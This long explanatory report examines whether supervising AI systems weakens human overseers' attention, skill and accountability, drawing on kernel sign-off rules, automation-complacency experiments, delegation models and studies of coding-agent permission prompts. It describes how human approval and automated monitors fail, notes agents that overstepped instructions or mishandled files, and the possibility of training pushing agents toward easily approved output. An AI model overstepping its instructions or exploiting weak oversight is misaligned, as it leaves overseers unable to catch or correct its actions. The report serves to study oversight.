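# How Working with AI Colleagues Changes the Standards and Vigilance of Human Overseers

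## Human overseers, AI colleagues and the argument that oversight erodes

Professionals in many occupations now check and approve work that an AI system has done, and often put their name to it. Since at least the early 1980s, automation researchers have worried that people who supervise machines gradually look less closely and lose the practice they need to notice or correct mistakes. AI systems that complete whole tasks have revived this worry and extended it to programmers, doctors and managers, whose occupations have their own rules about who checks what and who is responsible for it.

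Programmers who work on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, met the problem early. A large language model wrote all of a small change in version 6.15, including the note describing it. Sasha Levin, a kernel programmer, reviewed and tested the code and signed off on it, as Corbet reported in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (2025).

Every change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. Under the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, the signer certifies that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to pass it on under an open-source licence. Quality is covered by a separate "Reviewed-by" line, which states that the reviewer has examined the change and believes it is worthwhile and free of known problems that would argue against including it. The kernel's developers have since added requirements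 for people who sign AI-written code. Under the documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI assistant may find a bug, reproduce it, write a fix, test it and commit the result, but it may not sign or send anything. The human who signs must review all the code and take full responsibility for it, so the signature is now also supposed to guarantee that a particular person has read the work.

An overseer here is a person who monitors, reviews, approves or signs for work done by an AI system. Levin was one, and so was the maintainer who accepted the change, though the maintainer did not know it at the time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, such as editing files, as well as giving answers. Passi and Singh (2026) based their study *The Oversight Fallacy* on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They point out that the user of an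 agent hands over discretion along with the labour, because the agent's plan determines how the task gets done. They argue that overseers can intervene usefully only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have some control over it.

An AI colleague is an AI system that does a share of a team's work. It becomes an "AI employee" when the organisation also gives it a name, a role or a place on the organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent in a finance department that matches invoices to orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine payments. A human manager must still sign before any money is paid out. Of the 1,261 human-resources and finance managers they surveyed, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said AI agents already appear on their organisation's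 charts.

A professional norm is an occupation's shared expectation about how its members must do, check and report their work. In the summer of 2025, kernel developers were forming one through debate. According to Corbet's *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025), Steve Rostedt proposed writing down that a sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix it.

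### Five things that can change

When people complain that oversight is getting worse, they may mean a fall in any of these:

- attention, or how closely the overseer looks for signs of error (vigilance is the sustained form of it, directed at rare errors);
- skill, the ability to do the work unaided and so to recognise when it is wrong;
- felt responsibility, or how far overseers regard the result as theirs to answer for;
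- adherence to procedure, meaning that the overseer actually carries out the checks the rules require;
- willingness to report errors, including those the overseer let through.

Attention, skill and willingness to report need not change together. The maintainer who accepted Sasha Levin's patch, commenting online as nevets (2025), in *ReviewGPT*, admitted to missing that it deleted an annotation from the code "because I thought Sasha had written it", and Levin would not lightly have removed an annotation without mentioning it. The maintainer's attention had slipped, but they still had the skill to explain, in the same comment, why the deletion first looked like a bug, why it was likely harmless, and why it belonged in a separate patch. They were also still willing to report the miss, since they volunteered it in public.

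Overseers can keep following a procedure after they stop paying attention. Industrial plants traditionally had operators keep a written log to make them watch their instruments, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Overseers can also lose skill while still paying attention and following procedure. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out. An overseer who fixes an agent's mistake and tells nobody has failed only at reporting, but the next person gets no warning.

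### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so operators must still watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail. Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which gave operators most of their practice for the hard parts.

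The problem is clearest when an operator has to take over from the automation. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. The fine timing this requires fades with disuse, so a veteran who has only watched for years may control the process as a novice would. By the time an operator takes over, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency doesn't allow that time. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on skills their operators had learned by hand, which later generations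 would never have.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system well once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The firm also installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on human training.

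In this five-page paper, Bainbridge reasons from earlier studies and does not measure a decline. The argument about lost practice applies to programmers reviewing AI work as well as to control-room operators. The argument about time pressure applies less, because a programmer reading a finished patch can usually take time that an operator in an emergency lacks. Not every operator became passive. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present through the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual.

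### The erosion argument

Set out in full, the case that working with AI erodes oversight has five premises:

1. People check a system less when it has been reliable.
2. The checking they give up outweighs the accuracy the system gains, so that more errors escape, or worse ones.
3. The skill needed for checking decays, because the AI now does the work that kept it in practice.
4. Overseers feel less responsible when their organisation treats the AI as a colleague.
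5. Procedures and error reporting drift, and do not correct themselves.

The second premise gets the least discussion, but the argument depends heavily on it, because checking a better system less is not in itself a mistake. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of tasks wrong and the overseer catches 60% of those errors, so 4% of tasks go out wrong. If a better system gets only 5% of tasks wrong, the overseer can catch as few as 20% of the errors without letting more through than before. If the error rate is below 4%, the team does better than it used to even if nobody checks anything. The premise holds only if checking falls steeply or the remaining errors are unusually serious.

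Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, put the same trade-off into a formal model. When a worker hands a task to an AI system, the chance that it ends up right is

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*_w

where *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of getting it right, *φ* the chance that the worker detects an error, and *p*_w the chance that the worker, redoing the task, gets it right. With their illustrative values of 0.65 for the AI and 0.75 for the worker, a worker who never checks does worse than one who never uses the AI, and has to catch about 38% of its errors just to draw level. Some workers will rationally not bother, since checking costs them effort and the institution loses more from a failure than they do. In the model, then, AI makes good checkers more valuable to their employer and some poor checkers less so, without any laziness or bias. Small differences in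 ability can tip a worker from careful checking to none. But the model covers a single task with fixed abilities, so it supports a gap between workers and leaves open whether anyone gets worse with time.

Economists have a related reason to expect less checking. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the rarer an AI's errors become, the more an employer must pay to keep people looking for them. Knowledge at Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, adds that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but a result about pay cannot settle how professionals behave. There is at least experimental evidence for the fourth premise. Summarizing an experiment by Wiles's team, Krass writes in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that the results suggest treating agents as employees shifts accountability away from humans.

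The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) makes the most sweeping version of the argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person using an agent is also its supervisor, and has to pursue a goal while judging every step the agent takes towards it. Plans, tool calls and intermediate results arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission produce approval fatigue, in which people approve requests by habit without examining them. Because the agent does the work that would have exercised the overseer's judgement, the overseer also becomes less able to step in when it matters.

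Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may count approvals as successes and train on them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these weaken scrutiny further.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They also cite users' own reports of flagging attention and a brain-recording study of people writing essays with a language model. Neither supports the thesis strongly, because people judge their own attention poorly and essay writers are not overseers. The deskilling studies they cite are more directly relevant.

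Several of the reasons Mitchell and colleagues give, such as the volume of material and the poor design of the controls, would make oversight bad on an overseer's first day, before the job could have damaged the overseer. Better tools might be enough if the job is just close to impossible, but an overseer who is damaged by it also needs practice and rest. Mitchell and colleagues propose both kinds of remedy.

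### Telling a low catch rate from a falling one

One of those proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues write that the errors an overseer misses are "direct evidence of degraded judgement". But showing that judgement has degraded also requires knowing how many such errors the overseer would have caught earlier, or without the AI.

People miss many errors even when no AI is involved. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal sent 607 of its peer reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors deliberately added. The reviewers found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies the journal as the *BMJ* and puts the averages for the three papers between 2.58 and 3.0, so even the highest average was only a third of the errors. If the papers had come from an AI system, a reader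 might easily have blamed the AI for the reviewers' inattention.

A single catch rate can be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks. Participants found and fixed the defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round, close to the peer reviewers' rate, and in 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They had seen their first-round results in between, which may explain the improvement, and a laboratory session cannot show the effect of months of such work.

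Two comparisons within the study bear more closely on erosion. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, which suggests that checking needs skill but not that the skill decays. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents did not do detectably worse than people who seldom did, although we would expect them to if overseeing agents eroded vigilance. This evidence is weak because the study had few participants and did not control who had become a heavy user, but comparing heavy and light users is the right way to look for erosion.

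In 79% of the tasks where the study's participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Asking overseers how well they are doing will therefore not reveal a decline, which is why the errors have to be known in advance.

Each premise calls for its own comparison:

| Premise | Comparison | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| People check reliable systems less | Similar people using more and less reliable systems, with the same planted errors | Amount of checking, and catch rate |
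| Lost checking outweighs gained accuracy | The same kind of work before and after the better system arrives | All escaped errors, weighted by harm |
| Checking skill decays | The same people before and after a period of AI use, or a group that kept working unaided | Performance without the AI |
| Responsibility weakens | Identical work, presented at random as coming from a tool or from a colleague | Whom overseers hold responsible, and errors caught |
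| Procedures and reporting drift | The same workplace over months or years | Checks actually done, and reports as a share of known errors |

For the first premise, a drop in checking does not by itself show complacency. Complacency means checking less than the system's failures warrant, so showing it requires a standard for how much checking is right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets such a standard for a flight simulation by calculating the best way to divide attention among tasks. By that standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. Without a standard, calling people complacent can be unfair. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that the label blames the operator for what may be the fault of poor system design.

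The fifth premise, that drift does not correct itself, is the hardest to test because a researcher must watch long enough for a correction to occur. One case among the kernel developers suggests that drift can correct itself. Levin's use of a language model surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch, and months of argument followed. By the end of 2025 the developers had agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that submitters should disclose their tools, and the written rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The norm tightened, at least on paper, though Levin had promised to write the rules down without committing to enforce them.

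## Automation complacency: why people check reliable systems less

The erosion argument starts from the claim that people stop checking a system closely once it has worked well for a while. Psychologists have had experimental evidence for something like this since 1993, though it doesn't fit the claim neatly. Overseers can also miss errors for reasons unrelated to trust in a machine, which need to be separated out first.

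### Four reasons for missing an error

The oldest finding is that people miss more the longer they keep watch. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how Norman Mackworth set out in the 1940s to learn how long a shift airborne radar operators should work. Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other tasks, usually with at least half of the loss in the first fifteen minutes. A telephone call partway through the session temporarily improved performance, so Mackworth's participants could still see the jumps.

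People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, much like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. They had learned that the images rarely contained a tool, and they gave up on each one sooner. When an AI system seldom errs, its errors are rare targets of this kind for the people checking it.

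Both effects occur without any automation. Complacency, or under-checking, needs a system to rely on, and so does automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Here is a case of each that does not fit the other three:

- **Vigilance decrement.** A radar operator with no automated aid spots most of the blips in the first quarter of an hour and fewer an hour later, although they appear just as often.
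- **Low-prevalence effect.** A baggage screener, fresh from a break and working without software, misses a knife because the last few hundred bags held nothing.
- **Automation complacency.** A finance manager's invoice-matching agent has been right for months. The manager now answers email while it runs and no longer opens the invoices, so a mismatch that anyone would notice at a glance goes through.
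- **Automation bias.** On the first day with a screening tool, a recruiter reads a whole application carefully and decides to reject it, then switches to "interview" because the tool recommends it.

A shorter shift would help the radar operator but not the finance manager, who isn't tired. The recruiter looked at everything and still got it wrong, so checking more would not have helped. Real cases often combine these causes. Someone who approves an agent's hundredth request late in the afternoon may be tired, expect nothing to be wrong and trust the agent, and all three probably contribute to approval fatigue.

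### The flight-simulator experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They manually performed a tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

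The experimenters varied the routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected. This share stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about twenty minutes with the automation, participants in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those in the changing-reliability group. When watching the systems was a participant's only task, however, detection was very efficient and the routine's reliability made no difference.

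That last result makes it hard to attribute the misses to a vigilance decrement. If boredom had caused them, people with nothing else to do should have done badly too. More likely, participants had too many things to attend to and shifted their attention away from the one that seemed to be running fine without them.

Parasuraman and colleagues compared steady with changing reliability, which does not quite match the premise that people check a system less when it has been reliable. Some people in the steady condition had a routine that was consistently poor, so predictability seems to have reduced their checking. An overseer might therefore grow complacent about a mediocre AI system if it was consistently mediocre. The sessions also totalled only two hours, so they can show that complacency sets in quickly but not whether it deepens over months of work.

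Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later research and proposed that attention explains both complacency and automation bias. In their account, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They accept that automation bias partly reflects how people make decisions, but argue that it depends on similar attentional processes. For example, a person can see contrary evidence but give it too little thought.

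They conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and is not prevented by training or instructions. If an employer responds to missed errors with a memo about staying alert, it will therefore probably do little. More demanding training might still reduce complacency, since that finding covers only simple practice.

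This evidence supports one part of the erosion argument, that competent, well-meaning professionals will under-check automated systems. But if experts and novices are both prone to complacency, and it disappears when monitoring is the only task, then it looks more like a product of working conditions than like damage that builds up in a person. Someone who supervises four agents while writing a report is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks, and might check very well with only one agent to supervise and no report to write.

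### How much checking is right

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, thought that much of this research had not established how much checking would be right. Attention is limited, so checking an instrument that rarely fails leaves less attention for others that may need it. Someone who seldom checks a reliable system may therefore be dividing their attention as well as anyone could. Missing a failure doesn't prove otherwise, because even the best possible schedule of checks leaves gaps when a failure can occur.

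*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* uses a flight-simulation model to set a standard for correct checking. In that simulation, the best way to divide attention was the same whether or not the automation was reliable, so Moray's defence of checking a reliable system less did not apply. The participants who fell short of the standard were those with constant, highly reliable automation. Complacency should have made them less efficient over time, but they became more efficient, perhaps because they were still learning the task.

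For an overseer who reviews finished work, the standard is easier to write down. A check pays when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the piece of work contains an error, *L* the loss if the error escapes, *c* the chance that a check would catch it, and *k* the cost of checking. Suppose that an escaped error costs 1,000, a check catches 80% of errors, and a check costs 10. If the AI system gets 5% of its work wrong, each check is worth 0.05 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 40, four times its cost. If the system gets only 1% wrong, a check is worth 8 and no longer pays. The break-even point is an error rate of 1.25%. An overseer who stops checking at 1% is being sensible, and one who stops at 2%, where a check is still worth 16, is complacent. The two may look identical to a colleague at the next desk.

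Overseers seldom know how often a system makes errors. They estimate this largely from the errors they find, so if they stop checking, they find none and can come to believe that the system has improved.

Rare errors can also lower *c*. If the low-prevalence effect cuts the chance of catching an error from 80% to 50%, a check at a 2% error rate is worth 10, which is exactly what it costs. Because people are worse at finding what they rarely see, checking an improving system can stop being worthwhile sooner than the falling error rate alone would suggest. Error rates also vary between cases. A system that errs in 1% of cases overall might err in 6% of the unusual ones, and an overseer who can recognise those should keep checking them after they stop checking the rest.

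### When a better system lets more errors through

Whether one check is worth making is a separate question from whether the whole arrangement is getting safer. The share of work that goes out wrong is

escaped errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If an AI system makes errors in 5% of its outputs and its overseer catches 80% of them, 1.0% of outputs contain an uncaught error. Suppose a better system arrives and the overseer relaxes, catching only 30% of errors. Uncaught errors rise to 1.4% of outputs if the new system errs 2% of the time, but fall to 0.7% if it errs 1% of the time.

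The two sums fit together if the overseer's catch rate falls because they look at fewer pieces of work and not because they look less carefully. Checking three pieces in every eight, with an 80% chance of catching an error each time, gives an overall catch rate of 30%. With the same prices as before, and assuming that an error costs nothing once someone has caught it, 1,000 pieces of work come out like this:

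| AI error rate | Work checked | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Cost of checking | Loss from escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | 80% | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 2% | 3 in 8 | 30% | 14 | 3,750 | 14,000 | 17,750 |
| 2% | all | 80% | 4 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 1% | 3 in 8 | 30% | 7 | 3,750 | 7,000 | 10,750 |
| 1% | none | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

At a 2% error rate, the relaxed overseer lets through more errors than before but costs the organisation less in total, because of the time saved. They are still complacent, since checking everything would save another 3,750. At 1%, the overseer who still looks at three pieces in eight is checking slightly too much. A customer or patient may care only about the escaped errors, and would judge some of these rows differently from the organisation's accountant.

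All of this assumes that every error costs the same. If the better system has stopped making small slips but still makes serious mistakes, the average escaped error will cost more. Once that average has risen by more than about 43%, escaped errors cost more in total, even though their rate has fallen from 1.0% to 0.7%. At 1,500 per error, the seven escapes in the fourth row cost 10,500, more than the ten under the old system. Checking is also worthwhile again at that price, because each check is now worth 12. An organisation that counts errors without recording their severity could miss the higher cost.

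The second premise of the erosion argument, that reduced checking does more harm than the AI's improved accuracy does good, is therefore an empirical claim about particular systems and jobs, and it will be true of some of them. Research on the psychology of complacency can't establish the premise alone, because it doesn't measure how far the AI's own error rate has fallen.

### Over-delegation without any bias

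An overseer can correctly judge how much checking is worthwhile for them and still check too little for the employer, who has more to lose if an error gets through. Huang and colleagues propose a model based on this difference.

The worker in the model chooses how much of the work to hand to the AI and how hard to check its output. The worker's payoff is linear in the share handed over, so the best share is normally everything or nothing. That leaves three ways of working: by hand, with the AI and no checking, or with the AI and some checking. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore make the worker switch from careful manual work to using AI output unchecked.

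The illustrative values that Huang and colleagues use make the conflict easy to see. The worker gains 8 when a task comes out right and loses 6 when it comes out wrong. The employer gains 14 and loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. With success rates of 75% for the worker and 65% for the AI, take a worker for whom doing the task by hand costs 2 units of effort:

- By hand, the worker comes out at 2.5 on average and the employer at 6.9.
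- With the AI and no checking, the worker comes out at 3.1 and the employer at 4.9.

When the worker hands the task to the AI, the employer loses more than three times what the worker gains. Whether the worker then checks the AI's work depends on how many errors they can find with a given amount of effort. A weak checker does not check at all, because even a quick look takes more effort than it is worth to them. A somewhat better one checks only as much as their own stakes justify, which can still leave the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. In this example, the employer benefits from the AI only if the worker catches at least about a third of its errors.

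A more accurate AI can lower the share of tasks done correctly. Suppose another worker cannot spot the AI's errors but can do the task by hand for only 1 unit of effort, getting 75% of tasks right. While the AI gets 65% right, the worker does the task by hand because the payoff is higher than for handing it over (3.5 against 3.1). If the AI improves to 70%, the payoff for handing the work over rises to 3.8, so the worker does that instead, and the success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

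This kind of harm can occur only while the AI is less accurate than the worker would be alone, and AI systems now outperform people at many tasks. Once the AI in the example passes 75% accuracy, handing over the work improves the results even if nobody checks it. So the model applies only to tasks where professionals are still better than the system, but the system is good enough that they are tempted to rely on it.

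Huang and colleagues also consider workers who misjudge the AI. Workers who overrate it delegate even more work to it and do more damage, while those who underrate it keep doing the work themselves, so they miss some of the gains but also avoid losses.

The paper illustrates how an employer might put real data into the model, using records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases (44.7%). The AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI in 15 (39.5%), taking about a third less time per case than without it. Under the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors and should work without it. But that estimate of the clinician's checking ability rests on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. The exercise can therefore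 only illustrate the model, not test it, and the paper presents it as an illustration.

Huang and colleagues say they have yet to add learning and deskilling, among other things, to their model. But the model does complicate Moray's demand for a standard of correct checking, because a worker who never checks may fully meet their own standard while falling far short of their employer's. Anyone who calls that worker complacent therefore has to specify whose losses count.

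### Recruiters asleep at the wheel

People often cite a 2022 field experiment as evidence that better AI leads to worse oversight. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew which choices were correct. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive recommendations from an almost perfect AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, or to receive none. He told those with an AI how accurate it was.

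Each recruiter began with four applications without help and then did eight with the AI, learning after every decision whether it had been correct. The last 32 came without feedback, and those are the ones Dell’Acqua analysed, leaving out 19 recruiters who had failed an attention check. He scored accuracy in two ways, by whether the decision to interview was right and on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiter's confidence. Adding his estimate of each AI's effect to the average for recruiters without one gives these results:

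| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |

Recruiters with the bad AI scored higher than those with the good one on both measures. This result became well known, but the evidence for it is thin. The difference in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.5). The difference on the ten-point scale is borderline significant (*p* is 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). There is much stronger evidence for the difference in time. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, while those with the bad AI spent ten seconds longer. This fits better with the bad AI making recruiters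 more careful than with the good AI making them less careful.

Dell'Acqua had derived his prediction from a model much like the checking sum. A person can put in a fixed amount of effort to get the right answer for certain, or can accept the machine's signal. They accept it when the remaining chance of error matters less to them than the effort they would save. They always do the work themselves if the machine is useless, and never need to if it is perfect. With a machine of middling quality, they skip the cases where its answer seems very likely to be right, and some errors get through, so accuracy is lowest with these machines. "Asleep" is a harsh word for the person in this model, who behaves sensibly throughout, giving up accuracy only when it is worth less to them than the effort they save.

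The almost perfect AI raised the accuracy of recruiters who described themselves as less experienced by 16.8 percentage points, but that of more experienced recruiters by only 10.9. The more experienced recruiters followed the AI's advice less readily, which helped them somewhat when the AI was bad but hurt them a great deal when it was nearly always right. Expertise made people less complacent in this task, although Parasuraman and Manzey's review would suggest that it offers little protection. It also led them to overrule a system they should have followed.

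In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) thinks the usual lesson, that people check reliable systems too little, is backwards. The good AI was right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. They would have done better to accept every recommendation without reading the applications. By that standard they were checking too much, or at least overruling the AI too often. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. Dell'Acqua argues for keeping them because applicants can learn to game an algorithm, a danger his experiment could not include because its applications were built from survey data.

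Collins also points out that the recruiters got different descriptions of the two systems, as well as different advice. They were told that one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the other had performed "well" and made "some". Any of those words might have caused the difference in results. He expects that the effect on accuracy would not replicate, but is more hopeful about the effect on time and effort.

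Later accounts have tended to make the result sound more certain. The HBS AI Institute, in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, calls the findings "clear and striking". In a popular retelling, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than even those with no AI. Dell'Acqua's own estimates show them scoring about two points higher than the unaided group on correct decisions, though that difference too could be due to chance.

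Mollick describes another experiment, with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, in which the effect on accuracy was much larger. The firm deliberately picked a problem that the AI could not solve, combining a tricky statistical issue with misleading data. The share of consultants who got it right was 84% without AI and between 60% and 70% with it. Mollick says that they too had fallen asleep at the wheel. Because the problem was chosen to make the AI fail, the result shows how much harm wrong advice can do, but not how often it does harm. The experiment also compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show that people check a better system less than a worse one. The result is closer to automation bias than to complacency, as are the clinical experiments that give doctors a wrong answer from an AI.

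More recent work has not settled the matter. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi offer a theorem rather than empirical evidence, and Dissanayake and colleagues' comparison of frequent and occasional agent users was small. Dell'Acqua assigned AI quality at random, which remains the right kind of test for the first premise, but the better of his imperfect systems was wrong in 15% of cases. Repeating the experiment at error rates low enough that checking is no longer worthwhile would require each recruiter to review far more applications. If the system erred 1% of the time and each recruiter reviewed 32 applications, about seven in ten recruiters would never see an error.

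## Software teams: approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code

Programmers adopted AI agents earlier than people in most other professions, so software teams provide much of the evidence on how people oversee agents in daily work. While an agent is working, it may pause for permission to run a command or change a file, which the programmer grants or refuses. When the agent has finished, someone reviews the code it wrote.

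The wrong command can do harm as soon as it runs, by deleting data or exposing a password, and the damage may leave no trace in the finished code. Bad code does no harm until the team uses it, and a colleague can catch the error before then.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always check its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people careful, though heavy users may both see more incidents and approve more requests. These findings rely on volunteers'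 own accounts, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

### Permission prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission by default before running commands or modifying files. That month, Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users had approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

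Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably harmless. The rate alone cannot show that users click by reflex, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

The contrast with plans is only suggestive, because people have other reasons to reject a plan. They may want the agent to build something different, whereas few people have strong preferences about how it lists the files in a folder. In the company's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Plans also give the user more information than most approval prompts, which show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security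 as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

Even a short command can be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the script contains to run. An attentive user who reads that prompt learns hardly more than a tired user who skips it, so some of what looks like approval fatigue is due to poor design.

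Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules cover programs such as Python that can run any code, so they permit nearly everything. Some 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

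Turning off prompts can be sensible, for instance when the agent is working on a disposable copy with nothing valuable in it. But people also do it only to avoid the prompts. Before a small experiment for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers asked 16 people about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A standing permission given carelessly is worse than a single careless approval because it stays in force for later actions.

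*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. These reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes problems, because people don't report the cases where it works. They do suggest that when human approval fails, it is often because the user was never asked to approve the action.

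### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people catch dangerous actions, which approval rates alone cannot show. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

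The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had almost nothing to lose if a bad command ran, and being paid to get through a session gave them some reason to keep approving commands. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might do considerably better. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The catch rate in ordinary work could be well above 13.6%, but nobody has measured it.

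Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check, and its case is stronger if people perform badly. It had been more cautious in an earlier engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which put the approval rate at 93%. The article reported that the check missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and said the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high. After the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that "confirmation fatigue is real" but pointed out that the check had still let through 11% of the planted commands.

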